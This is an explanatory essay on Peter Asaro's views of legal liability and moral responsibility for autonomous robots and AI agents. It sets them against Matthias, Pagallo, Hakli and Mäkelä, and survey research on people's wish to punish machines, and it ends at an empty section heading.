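# Peter Asaro on liability and responsibility for autonomous artificial agents

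## Why did Asaro look to the law to decide who answers for a robot?

Peter Asaro is a philosopher of science, technology and media who teaches at The New School in New York. According to The New School's *Peter Asaro* page, he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which works on limits for autonomous weapons. Since 2006 he has asked who should answer for the harm when a robot or a program acts without direct human control and hurts somebody.

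Asaro came to use the term "autonomous artificial agent" for a machine whose behaviour may surprise even the people who built it. His "liability problem" is how to keep people legally liable for what these agents do. The related "responsibility problem" is how to make sure that people take moral responsibility for the autonomous technologies they make and use. By the time of *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016), he thought that legal concepts needed rethinking, though he had been more confident in them ten years earlier.

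### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, gave the problem its best-known form in 2004. His paper *The responsibility gap* begins with how people ordinarily assign blame for machines. An operator who runs a machine as the manual prescribes accepts responsibility for the results, but if a flaw makes the machine depart from the manual, responsibility passes back to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This practice assumes that responsibility requires control, meaning that people can justly be held responsible only for what they knew enough about and could have chosen to do differently.

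Machines that learn upset this arrangement because they keep changing their own rules after they leave the factory. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that records which terrain was hard to cross, uses that record to steer and drives into a hole. The technician on Earth did not command this, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the accident resulted from what the vehicle learned on Mars. In another example, an adaptive lift leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. In a third, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

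Matthias argued that in cases like these nobody has enough control to answer for the harm. He called this a responsibility gap. Society could either give up the machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He meant both legal liability and moral blame, and for most of the argument he did not separate them.

Marino and Tamburrini (2006) replied in *Learning robots and human responsibility* that the control condition may well govern moral blame, but that courts have long made people pay for things they did not control. Parents can be liable for damage their children do, pet owners for their animals, and factory owners for their workers. Manufacturers can be liable on the principle that whoever takes the profit also bears the losses. Marino and Tamburrini concluded that there was no responsibility gap, though fitting old rules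 to a new kind of case would be hard.

The argument continues. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the literature into "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can deal with it. Asaro's early work is closer to the deflationists. His first essay on the subject appeared in the same journal issue as Marino and Tamburrini's, but he did not cite Matthias in it and had his own reasons for turning to the law.

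### The legal vocabulary

Whether the law can hold someone responsible for harm a robot causes depends on which rule a court applies, because the rules differ in what a victim has to prove.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal person | Anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name | A company can own a warehouse and be sued over a fire there; its forklift can do neither |
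| Negligence | Liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk | A toymaker sells a robot with small loose parts and no warning, and a child chokes |
| Product liability | A maker's or seller's liability for harm caused by a defective product | A kettle with a faulty thermostat starts a fire, and the manufacturer pays |
| Vicarious liability | One party's liability for another's acts | A bakery pays when its driver hits a cyclist on the delivery round |
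| Strict liability | Liability for harm without any need to prove fault | A quarry pays for a neighbour's cracked walls, however carefully its crew set the charges |
| Joint and several liability | A rule that lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several liable parties | A bankrupt software firm and a solvent camera maker both contributed to a crash, and the camera maker pays for all of it |

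These categories overlap. Product liability, for instance, may be strict or may rest on negligence. Vicarious liability is also easy to confuse with an employer's own carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) gives the example of a store manager who hires a known heavy drinker to make deliveries, and the employee then assaults customers in their homes. The manager may be liable for negligent hiring because the manager was at fault in hiring him. Vicarious liability doesn't require the employer to be at fault, because it follows from the employer's relationship with the employee.

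None of these rules holds the robot itself liable. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI under current law as "mere property", with no rights or duties of its own.

### The 2006 essay

Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, began with a robot that receives conflicting orders from two people, and asked whether it should obey its owner or the person with the more ethical request. People face such choices all the time, but a designer has to build in a robot's way of choosing. He wrote that even where the robot learns its rules, the designer of the learning method remains responsible for how well the method works.

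"Robot ethics" can mean the ethics built into robots, the ethics of the people who make and use them, or the ethics of how people treat them. Asaro treated all three as parts of one question, how to distribute responsibility across a socio-technical system made up of the machine and its designers, manufacturers, owners and users. Suppose a self-driving car obeys every traffic law while carrying a fugitive across a state line. Nobody would hold the car responsible for breaking the law on fugitives, and they would look instead to the people around it. Drivers bear most of the responsibility for ordinary cars, and Asaro held that whoever designs an automated driver takes over that responsibility.

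Asaro also considers a hospital robot that dispenses medicines. It might serve patients first come, first served until an epidemic, when someone has to decide whose need is greater. Reasonable people disagree about that, so a robot that follows a fixed policy enforces one side's morality. Institutions already use rules to shield individuals from hard decisions, and Asaro saw that they could use robots to shield staff in the same way. He proposed challenging the policy and holding the institution and the robot's makers accountable for it, much as one would if a clerk were applying the rule.

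Asaro distinguished causal agency, the ability to bring things about, from moral agency, which requires choosing one's actions and being answerable for them. Every robot is already a causal agent. Legal agency, being answerable in law, is distinct from both. Asaro proposed a continuum from amoral things to full moral agents, rejecting the idea that these are the only two options.

At the bottom of the scale are tools, such as guns and cars, which extend what their users do. Next come robots that make morally significant decisions without any moral reasoning, as someone could by rolling dice. Above these are robots with some ethical reasoning built in, and then robots that can revise that reasoning as they learn. Full moral agency might also require consciousness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and reflection on one's own principles. Society already treats children as belonging in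 the middle of the scale, since they cannot sign contracts and nobody holds them fully responsible for what they do. Asaro called such cases quasi-moral agents, meaning that they are more than tools but less than full agents, and that their responsibility is limited accordingly.

The continuum allows for a time when designers are no longer responsible for a robot, as parents are generally not responsible for their grown children. But Asaro warned against acting as if that time had come. He expected "great temptations" to assign moral agency to robots too early, and the people acting through the robots could then avoid responsibility for what they did. This worry is about human conduct, so it holds whatever one thinks of machine minds. A company that can blame its robot has a reason to call the robot an agent. Asaro listed things full agency might require but didn't say which of them would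 be enough, so the essay gives no test for when assigning agency would no longer be too early.

Asaro gave two reasons for starting from law instead of moral theory. The first was that engineers would probably begin building ethical robots because the law required it, so the law would shape what they built. The second was that philosophers have no single accepted moral theory, while courts, despite their disagreements, do "a pretty good job" of settling who was responsible. People can therefore use legal ideas of agency and responsibility now, without first knowing which moral theory is right. The law also has long practice in dividing responsibility among many parties, as a socio-technical system requires.

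The practical reason is good, but more limited than it may seem. A court can decide who pays without deciding who deserved blame, so a legal answer may leave the moral question unresolved. Negligence also depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and Matthias said the makers of learning machines could not foresee what their machines would do. Asaro ran into this difficulty in his next paper.

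### Robots as products

Asaro worked out the legal approach in *Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective*, a paper for an April 2007 workshop on robot ethics in Rome. Its civil-law argument also appears in the fifth chapter of *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy. The chapter credits Asaro for his contribution and contains, almost word for word, sentences that later writers quote from the 2007 paper. The account here follows the chapter's version.

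Asaro starts by distinguishing criminal law, which punishes, from civil law, which compensates. If a toy robot fires plastic missiles and children choke on them, the parents sue the manufacturer for money. If somebody builds a bomb into a robot and kills people in the street, the state prosecutes the builder. Asaro sets punishment aside at first because civil law fits the robots that exist, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether a robot has intentions or consciousness. Even if robots are no different from toasters or cars, the makers of Furby and AIBO still have to answer for the harm their products do.

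Matthias used the same robot dog, AIBO, but reached nearly the opposite verdict because he asked a narrower question. He asked whether Sony could have predicted that this dog would learn to gallop and hit this child. A negligence claim usually depends on whether the maker should have foreseen that a robot which changes its own gait might knock over a toddler. The answer may well be yes, even if nobody could have predicted the particular collision.

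Lin and colleagues write that a manufacturer can be negligent by failing to warn customers of a danger it knows about, or by failing to take proper care against one it should have noticed. In the second case, the victim's lawyers bring in experts to testify that the risk was obvious. Matthias allowed, in a footnote to his lift example, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He called this a different point, but the stranded executive's lawyer could base the whole case on it.

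A court can also divide responsibility, and might find one party 10 per cent responsible and another 90. A poor object-recognition algorithm, a bad camera and a weak battery may together cause a robot to do damage, so each engineer has to think about how a component behaves when others fail. Owners may be partly responsible because of the instructions they gave, and users may have knowingly accepted some risks. Joint and several liability changes who pays, but a court can still recognise that the parties contributed unequally.

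Liability is harder to settle when robots learn to act in ways "which extend beyond their intended design". Asaro calls the question of which risks are foreseeable, even in principle, "a deep and vexing problem". A manufacturer's usual defence is that it did what others in the industry do, but this only compares its care with theirs, and a young industry may have no settled practice. The proposed remedy is for the industry to write standards, which would give courts something to judge a manufacturer against but would not make unforeseeable acts foreseeable.

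Lawmakers have since addressed part of the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. The directive counts software and AI systems as products and makes producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise from what a system learns after deployment. A producer in the position of Matthias's lift-maker could no longer escape liability simply by pointing out that the machine had changed itself. Liability still requires a defect, though, and US law has not settled whether such an agent is a product or a service. Asaro's decision to begin with product liability looks sound, but the fault-based version he began with covers less than he might have hoped.

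### Robots that act for someone else

The other half of the civil-law argument concerns people who answer for somebody else. Children are again the example of a quasi-agent, because the law protects them as persons but lets them enter most legal arrangements only through a parent or guardian. Lin and colleagues expected courts to treat some robots as quasi-agents long before any robot became a legal person.

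Asaro then turned to the law of agency, the rules for a person (the agent) who acts with authority for another (the principal). If an athlete's agent signs a contract, it binds the athlete, unless the agent has acted improperly. Under the same rule, whoever gave a robot permission to act on their behalf is responsible for what it does. Asaro suggests a statute to make this explicit if existing law is not clear enough. He adds that lawmakers would have to draft it carefully, because too heavy a burden would discourage people from owning robots, and a rule aimed only at owners would protect manufacturers who sold bad designs.

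An obvious objection to Asaro's analogy with agency law is that an agent has to agree to be one, and a robot cannot agree to anything. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) raises this objection about software bots, but argues that a company that sends out a bot is bound by what the bot does, whether or not the bot counts as an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law only as a guide to when liability should arise, without claiming that it applies directly to machines. Asaro's analogy is also safer when read this way, because it then needs only the premise that someone who benefits from acting at a distance should also bear the responsibility.

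Talent agents make contracts, but robots also break things and injure people, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. For injuries, the closer comparison is employment, where the employer's liability has limits. If a bakery's driver hits a cyclist on the delivery round, the bakery pays. If the driver has abandoned the round to visit a friend across town, lawyers call this a "frolic", and the bakery generally does not pay. *Machines Without Principals* applies the idea to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which at some point stops being anybody's agent.

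The cyclist can still sue a driver who was on a frolic, but cannot sue a robot. If courts treated everything unexpected that a robot learned as a frolic, owners would escape liability in exactly the cases that worried Matthias, and the responsibility gap would return. If courts treated nothing as a frolic, an owner would pay for everything the robot did, including harm caused by bad design. The permission rule in Lin and colleagues does not settle how much of a robot's unexpected behavior courts should treat as a frolic.

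### Pagallo's objection

Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, thought that Asaro had changed too little of the existing legal framework. In *Killers, fridges, and slaves*, Pagallo (2011) quoted the 2007 paper's line about toasters and cars as an example of how lawyers then saw robots, and argued that this view would not last. He reasoned that robots act on people's behalf and, because they learn, become unpredictable to their designers as well as their users. The law would therefore need a new kind of no-fault responsibility for the behaviour of others. In a conference abstract, he accepted Asaro's case for starting from law but held that this liability meant rethinking the traditional framework, "pace Asaro".

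This is a somewhat unfair description of Asaro. In the version that Lin and colleagues printed, the toaster line is a supposition, meant to show how much the law can do even if robots are nothing special. A few pages later, Asaro discusses quasi-agents and the rule that whoever gives a robot permission to act is responsible for its actions. That rule already makes people responsible for another's behaviour, and Asaro was willing to see a new statute for it. Pagallo's own models are also hardly new to the law. He compares robots to children, pets and employees, and borrows the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave trade with and that usually limited what the master owed.

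But Pagallo noticed that these models allow different defenses, which Asaro does not discuss. Parents can escape liability by proving that they could not have prevented what the child did. Animal owners can escape it by proving that a chance event caused the harm. Employers are often liable whatever care they took, so long as the employee was doing the job. If the law treats Matthias's galloping robot dog as a child, a family that could not have stopped it owes nothing, and the injured toddler's parents may have nobody to claim against except Sony. If the law treats it as an employee, the family pays, perhaps up to a cap. Asaro used the child to show that responsibility can be limited and the hired agent to show that it can pass back to a principal. He did not say which model should govern when a robot does something nobody expected, and the victim's compensation can depend on that choice.

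## Can a machine itself be responsible for what it does?

Whether a court treats a robot as a child, a pet or an employee, a person or a company pays the damages. Asaro also considered whether the machine itself could be responsible. He thought no existing machine could be, but he did not rule it out for later ones.

### Causing harm and answering for it

A falling branch that dents a car causes the damage but owes the driver nothing. A robot that dents a car has also sensed its surroundings and selected a movement, but this is still only causal agency. This added complexity doesn't by itself give the robot the legal or moral agency that would make it answerable for the dent.

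The word "autonomous" can cause confusion here because engineers and philosophers use it differently. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, point out that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can perceive, learn and act without an outside operator. Philosophers usually mean that an agent can choose its own goals and reflect on its own values. A robot vacuum cleaner might be autonomous in the engineers' sense, but not in the philosophers' sense, because it did not choose cleaning as its goal.

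Something can also be a legal agent without being a moral one, or the reverse. A company can be sued, though philosophers usually hold that only the people in it are morally responsible. An enslaved person in ancient Rome was a moral agent whom the law treated largely as property. So making robots legal persons would not show that they deserve blame, and a robot that somehow acquired a conscience would not gain legal status as a result.

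Asaro published *Determinism, Machine Agency, and Responsibility* in the journal *Politica & Società* in 2014. In his 2016 paper, he lists causal, legal and moral agency as kinds of agency that artificial systems might have, but leaves distinguishing them for later.

### What punishment is for

A person who uses a robot to commit a crime is the criminal. *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto*, an essay on AI and criminal law, mentions Legal Tender, a mid-1990s project that claimed to let remote viewers use a robot to alter supposedly genuine banknotes. Anyone who defaced money that way could not use the robot as an excuse. The essay also discusses a "Robot Kleptomaniac", an imagined machine that chooses and commits a crime itself. It notes that Asaro took this sort of possibility seriously in his work on war, where he envisaged robots that start accidental wars or even revolutions.

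The chapter by Lin and colleagues to which Asaro contributed explains why criminal law has trouble with such a machine. A crime deserves punishment even if the wrongdoer has already compensated the victim, because the wrongdoer also owes a debt to society. Punishment traditionally aims to make the wrongdoer settle that debt (retribution), improve the wrongdoer (reform) and discourage other people (deterrence).

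Lin and colleagues argue that retribution, reform and deterrence all require a moral agent. Something without moral agency can do harm but cannot be guilty, so it owes no debt, and the harm is closer to an accident than a crime. Reform means improving someone's character, whereas changing a robot's software is only a repair. Deterrence works because a would-be burglar who hears about another burglar's sentence recognises that he could be punished for the same choice. A robot that cannot make this comparison has no reason to behave differently after a court punishes another robot.

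The argument about deterrence is weaker than the one about guilt because it depends on the effects of punishment, and the argument about guilt doesn't. Suppose a penalty for one delivery robot changes the software of every robot in the fleet. The others would then behave better without being moral agents. Lin and colleagues allow that training and learning in AI might fulfil some aspects of reform and deterrence. But if retraining the fleet prevents the next accident, the company can retrain it without punishing a robot.

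The argument is also somewhat circular. Lin and colleagues say that any definition of moral agency must pick out who can be punished, which makes it partly true by definition that only moral agents can be punished. The same problem affects a test they take from the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who imagined an AI managing a trust. To decide whether the AI could stand trial in its own right, a court would ask whether it had moral agency and whether the court could punish it, for instance by a fine or imprisonment. Solum concluded that an AI could in principle become a legal person, but that it was unclear how anyone would know that a particular AI had done so.

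### Why robots are not like companies

Companies are a counterexample to the claim that crime requires a moral agent. They own property and sign contracts, and courts convict them of fraud and criminal negligence. Lin and colleagues quote an English Lord Chancellor's complaint that corporations have "no soul to damn and no body to kick". Asaro adapted the line for the title of a 2011 chapter, *A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn*. He cited that chapter in 2016 when he wrote that treating artificial agents as fictitious persons, like corporations, "does not really solve the problem".

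Lin and colleagues explain that a company exists to make money, so a fine undermines that purpose. Courts can also split up or dissolve a company, and prosecutors can charge the individuals who took part in the crime. But a fair punishment is hard to design, because a company's stakeholders have different connections to its wealth.

A fine might not punish a robot, because the robot might have no purpose that the fine would frustrate. A hospital robot that dispenses medicines does not want money, and locking it in a cupboard would inconvenience only the hospital. Robots have bodies, but Lin and colleagues note that corporal punishment presupposes human desires and fears, such as fear of pain or death. Destroying a robot that has hurt someone would be a precaution against further harm, like putting down a dangerous dog. Lin and colleagues leave open whether engineers could build a robot that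 a court could genuinely punish.

The comparison also fails because punishing a company works through people, whether or not the company is a moral agent. When a court fines a company, its directors read the judgment, worry about their jobs and change how the company behaves. A robot has no directors who could respond this way. The people who might change their behaviour are its owner and its maker, and a court can fine them directly.

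Legal personhood might still help with compensation, which doesn't require guilt. In 2017, a European Parliament report proposed a status of "electronic persons" for highly autonomous robots, with their own rights and obligations. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Will Punishing Robots Become Imperative in the Future?*, suggest how such a robot could fund compensation. For example, a self-driving taxi might keep part of each fare in its own account in case of an accident.

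Critics of electronic personhood feared that it would shield people from liability they deserved. If a victim can claim only from the taxi's account, the company's loss is limited to the money it left there, much as the *peculium* usually limited what a Roman master owed. Lima and colleagues avoid this by keeping manufacturers and users liable alongside the machine. But then the account is only a reserve, which the company could set up without making the taxi a person.

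### Which copy is the legal person?

A legislature that wanted to make robots legal persons would still have to define what counts as one robot. Asaro asked whether the legal subject would be a particular running copy of a program or, as copyright law might suggest, all its copies together.

Suppose a firm runs a thousand delivery robots on the same program, and one of them injures a pedestrian. If each running copy is a separate person, the court can shut down the one that caused the injury, but the other 999 will keep operating with the same fault. If all the copies are one person, the court can stop the whole fleet, which might make sense for a fault they share. But if the robots have been learning in different neighbourhoods, some may no longer have the fault, and the court would be punishing them for something they would not have done. The firm might also delete the guilty copy and restore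 it from a backup made the day before the accident, and it isn't obvious whether the restored robot has done anything wrong.

A legislature could require each robot to have a registration number and an insurance policy, and declare that the number identifies the legal person. That would settle which account an injured pedestrian is paid from, but it would not show that the robot with that number deserves punishment, since a clerk could have assigned the numbers differently.

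Asaro thought that treating artificial agents as legal persons was "likely to be the easier problem". If machines one day qualify, some or all of existing liability law could apply to them. He was more immediately concerned about machines that act on their own before they qualify as persons.

### Could an engineered machine ever be responsible?

In his 2016 paper, Asaro allows that artificial agents might eventually become legal and moral agents. Hakli and Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, doubt that an engineered robot could become a moral agent, whatever its abilities.

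Hakli and Mäkelä point out a weakness in the usual argument against robot responsibility. A philosopher names a capacity that responsibility requires, such as the capacity to suffer, and observes that robots lack it. Roboticists then answer that they will build it into the next generation. So Hakli and Mäkelä assume, for the sake of argument, a robot with consciousness and emotions that can reflect critically on its values and adopt the ones it has most reason to hold.

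Hakli and Mäkelä first consider whether such a robot might be like a human group. A committee's members give it its purpose and its way of making decisions, and they remain in control of their own actions on its behalf. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore think it would be unfair to hold the committee morally responsible in its own right. They admit that this argument doesn't fully carry over to robots, which at some point begin to act without continuous human control.

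Hakli and Mäkelä's main argument therefore concerns the robot's past. They borrow from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that a person's autonomy depends partly on how they acquired their values. In one of Mele's examples, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day. She has a psychological twin with exactly the same devotion to philosophy, except that somebody else implanted it. Ann is autonomous and her twin is not, though their present states of mind are the same. Hakli and Mäkelä think an engineered robot is in the twin's position.

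One of Hakli and Mäkelä's own examples makes this less convincing. The son of a tyrannical soldier adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing and eventually becomes a peace activist. They use the story to ask whether a robot could ever revise its goals like this, but they later grant the robot the ability to reflect on its values and change them. The son did not choose his father, and if he can make his values his own by examining them, it is hard to see why the robot could not.

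The comparison with Ann's twin is also imperfect. Whoever manipulated the twin presumably overrode values she already had. A new robot has no earlier values to override, so its design may be more like a child's inborn temperament than like brainwashing. A defender of Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that a designer deliberately chooses a robot's goals, whereas nobody selects a child's genes to serve a goal. That reply is strong if the designer has fixed the goals permanently, but much weaker if the robot can reject them.

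Philosophers of free will also disagree about whether an agent's history affects its responsibility. If responsibility depends only on how an agent responds to reasons now, then being designed doesn't prevent a machine from being responsible. If history does matter, a designer might still leave a robot enough freedom to develop its own values. So the argument from design seems to limit how someone could build a responsible machine, without ruling one out.

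In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Gudmunsen takes a position between these, arguing that designed systems generally cannot be responsible because they lack autonomy, but that some specific types of design might avoid the problem. Gudmunsen considers letting artificial agents evolve the most promising route. In 2006, Asaro had listed consciousness as a possible requirement for moral agency. Gudmunsen denies that it is required, because people competently recognise moral agents without knowing who is conscious. Gudmunsen adds that a machine could respond correctly to moral reasons and still not be responsible if it relied on somebody else's moral judgement. That would apply to many robots with ethics built in, including a hospital robot that follows its makers' policy on whom to treat first.

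Some philosophers have made the more moderate proposal that people and machines acting together form "hybrid agents", in which the machine is responsible for its share. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), arguing that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either. Their argument challenges Asaro's idea of a quasi-moral agent, at least for robots. A child has limited responsibility partly because the child is growing into a full moral agent, which may not be true of a robot. The law can still treat a robot as a quasi-agent when deciding who pays, because that doesn't require the robot to deserve blame.

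*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) defends nearly the opposite view about future military robots. It argues that engineers should want these robots to respond to moral considerations and to human criticism and blame, and that robots with these abilities can someday be built. If such a robot committed a war crime, the paper argues, it would be blameworthy, and there would be reasons to punish it, partly because punishment would have good effects. If the robot could really understand criticism, much of what Lin and colleagues say about reform and deterrence would no longer apply. But anyone who accepts the argument from design would still deny that the robot was to blame.

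### The wish to punish machines

People may want to punish a robot whether or not philosophers think it deserves punishment. Lima and colleagues tested this with 3,315 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They published early results in 2020 and a fuller analysis in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021).

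Each participant read about a harmful act in either medicine or war. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI program, a robot or a human being had done it, and whether the agent was "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". Participants then rated the agent from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("very"). The average ratings were:

| Judgement | AI programs and robots | Human beings |
|---|---|---|
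| How responsible the agent was | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much punishment it deserved | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware it was of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish machines less than people, but still considerably, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. They made little distinction between robots and AI programs.

Before participants read a story about a machine, they rated whether punishing such a machine would work, on a five-point scale with zero in the middle. On average, they thought punishment would not achieve retribution (−0.89) or deterrence (−0.75), although they thought a machine could learn from its wrongful actions (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55), which the researchers regard as preconditions for civil and criminal liability respectively. People want to punish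 machines, but they don't think it would work and would not give machines anything a court could take away. Lima and colleagues call this conflict the "punishment gap".

Participants disagreed a lot about punishing machines. The standard deviation was 1.28, higher than if their responses had been spread evenly over the four possible answers, so many must have been near the extremes. The researchers report that a significant number wanted no punishment at all. Those who expected punishment to deter machines also tended to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34), so some participants were less inconsistent than the averages suggest. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to be demographically representative, gave similar results. But both surveys used short stories about medicine and war, without the background a court would hear, and people might judge a delivery robot differently.

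The findings bear on Asaro's early worry that people would be tempted to treat robots as moral agents too soon, and so let the humans behind them escape responsibility. At least in these stories, participants blamed the machine without excusing everyone else. They blamed the human supervisor less when the machine was completely autonomous, but they blamed the others connected with it, such as the manufacturer, more.

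Lima and colleagues suggested in 2020 that punishing machines might satisfy the public and help victims move on, provided the humans stayed liable too. This seems a poor reason to put a robot on trial. If people are satisfied because they wrongly believe the robot has suffered, the court is only pretending to punish it. The surveys also did not test whether punishing the manufacturer would satisfy people just as well.

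A better argument for punishing machines borrows from existing criminal law. Some offences require no proof of a guilty mind, and courts can convict a company by attributing to it what its employees knew and intended. A legislature could apply the same rules to robots. A conviction would express society's condemnation, and it might deter developers who did not want to lose a valuable machine. But attributing a developer's guilty mind to a robot requires a guilty developer, whom the state could prosecute instead. If no human had a guilty mind, there would be nothing to attribute. Making robots criminally liable would also require radical changes to the law, and smaller changes to the rules for people might achieve as much.

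*Forms of Robot Liability* similarly concludes that punishing robots is at present neither coherent nor practical, but that countries could extend companies' criminal responsibility to cover harm by robots that a company controls and that operate for its benefit. A court would then have a defendant with money and directors. This would not help someone injured by a hobbyist's home-built robot.

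## Why did he come to think existing liability law is not enough?

If robots cannot be held responsible for the harm they do, courts have to hold people or companies responsible instead. In about 2013, Asaro thought existing law mostly allowed this. In *Legal Issues with Robots*, a news article for computing professionals in *Communications of the ACM*, he said that for the most part product liability applies to robots "as it always has". He expected some difficult cases, which courts would settle by making new precedents. One example is a driver who thinks a self-driving car is doing something unsafe, takes over and crashes. Asaro called the question of who was at fault "a very fuzzy area", because the answer depends on people's accounts of what they saw, though courts regularly deal with unreliable witnesses.

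In the 2016 paper, Asaro wrote that traditional approaches to liability "are inadequate for dealing with autonomous artificial agents" because these agents can be unpredictable and because they act in the world without being legal agents.

### What changed after 2013

This is partly because he had a different kind of machine in mind. The magazine article discusses driverless cars and a robot that lets doctors see patients remotely, which their makers can test before anyone relies on them. The 2016 paper is mainly about machines that keep learning after release. Asaro accepts that engineers can still test what such a machine has already learned, "as with traditional engineering", so he could have held both views at once. Mark Chinen, a law professor at Seattle University, did hold both. He wrote in *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility* (2016) that existing doctrines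 seem to work fairly well for less sophisticated machines, but he thought that the more a machine decides for itself, the harder it becomes to justify holding people responsible for it.

Learning machines had troubled Asaro since at least 2007, when the proposed remedy was for the industry to write standards. By 2014, in a passage from *Determinism, Machine Agency, and Responsibility* that Chinen quotes, he was asking for new theories of punishment, agency and responsibility that apply to "systems of humans and machines working together". Chinen points out that this is different from humans using machines in their work. Product liability is built around makers and users, and has no obvious place for a machine that is more like a colleague.

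Asaro also changed his mind about the remedy. In 2006 he wanted to distribute responsibility across the whole socio-technical system of people and machines. Ten years later, he dismissed proposals to design accountability into such systems as an "ad hoc effort to maintain traditional concepts". He hoped for something simpler and more powerful, but admitted that it was "not yet clear how this might work".

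The paper was the start of a larger project. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had recommended a grant of $116,974 for the project. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*, the project was to produce "a book-length publication" with theoretical results and policy recommendations. In September 2016 the institute listed the 2016 paper as the project's only publication. It is not clear whether the book ever appeared.

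The paper's claim that existing liability law is inadequate already appears, almost word for word, in the project's abstract. The paper also lists a survey of existing theories of liability as work still to be done. Asaro had studied the law before, but here he called it inadequate before doing the survey that might have shown this.

### The kill switch and the policy lever

Asaro's argument starts with older machines. A person operating a car or a steam engine can stop it, and Asaro calls this a "kill switch". The operator also gives governments somebody to regulate, for instance by licensing drivers and fining dangerous ones. He calls this a "policy lever". This lever has never worked perfectly, and in a footnote he mentions environmental damage, where so many people each do a little harm that it is difficult to trace the harm to any of them.

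Autonomous agents weaken both kinds of control. An unsupervised program may do damage before anyone knows to stop it. People may also feel less responsible for a machine they cannot predict. Kumar reports that Asaro made this point about military commanders at a conference on AI ethics, saying that they "don't internalize responsibility in the same way".

Unpredictability is a legal problem because liability depends heavily on what a manufacturer could foresee. Suppose a company tests a warehouse robot for a year and then sells it. The tests still describe the robot if it stops learning at that point, but if it keeps learning, its behaviour comes to depend on what happens in each warehouse and the tests become out of date. Asaro thinks a machine capable of open-ended learning might learn things its manufacturer could not have foreseen, perhaps even in principle.

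He doesn't think unpredictability defeats liability by itself, because a court could hold liable whoever introduced it. The difficulty comes when the unpredictable thing also acts on its own without being answerable in law. With most products, a surprise leads back to a person. If somebody attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the attacker is liable. If a car's brakes fail, the owner may have neglected to replace the pads, the mechanic may have fitted them badly, or the manufacturer may never have told owners that pads wear out. When a learning machine does something surprising, the cause may be the data it learned from, and nobody can sue a dataset. (Asaro makes an exception for cases where someone deliberately interferes with the data.)

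Ordinary liability can handle unpredictability and the lack of legal agency separately. A kettle is not a legal agent, but if it starts a fire its maker could have foreseen, the victim can sue the maker. An employee who leaves work duties for personal business may be unpredictable, but the victim can sue the employee. The victim of an unpredictable machine that is not a legal agent may be unable to sue either the maker or the machine. This explains why Asaro thinks machines that qualify as legal persons would be the easier case. The victim could sue the machine, although a machine with no money could not pay damages.

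Asaro thinks justice requires that the people who will be liable for an agent can understand the risk they are taking on and have some means of controlling it. By this standard, a rule that only determines who pays could be unjust even if it compensated every victim.

### Was the harm really unforeseeable?

One of the paper's few real examples is a shopping program that bought illegal items on the darknet, a hidden part of the internet, as part of an art project. Asaro mentions it in one sentence, as evidence that autonomous agents were already breaking laws. The example fits his argument rather badly, because anyone who sends a program shopping in a market known for illegal goods can foresee that it may buy some, even without knowing which. If one of the purchases had hurt somebody, a court could have found the artists careless without any new concept of agency. A prosecutor who had to prove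 that they intended to buy a particular item might have had more trouble.

The same reply works against many of the cases that worry Asaro. As in the case of Matthias's galloping robot dog, courts usually ask whether the maker should have foreseen the kind of harm, and the exact event matters much less. Releasing a machine that nobody can predict may also be careless in itself, especially if its makers put no limits on what it can do. Asaro comes close to conceding this when he says the law could hold liable whoever introduced the unpredictability.

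Dogs are another problem for Asaro's diagnosis. A dog acts on its own, can surprise its owner and is not a legal agent, yet the law has dealt with dog bites for centuries. So unpredictability and a lack of legal agency can't together be enough to stop the law from assigning liability. Asaro needs to add that people know roughly how dogs behave, but may not know this about a machine that never stops learning.

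With that addition, he has a point. A delivery robot's body limits the kinds of harm it can do, so its maker can list most of them. Such a list would be much harder to write for a program that can send email, spend money and write software. A court could say that some sort of unlawful act was foreseeable, but with a description that broad, almost everything is foreseeable and the test no longer separates careful companies from careless ones. If a company took every reasonable precaution, it was not negligent, and the victim may get nothing. That already happens after accidents involving careful human drivers. Whether it is tolerable for autonomous agents probably depends on how often it happens and how bad the harm is.

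### Casey's defence of negligence law

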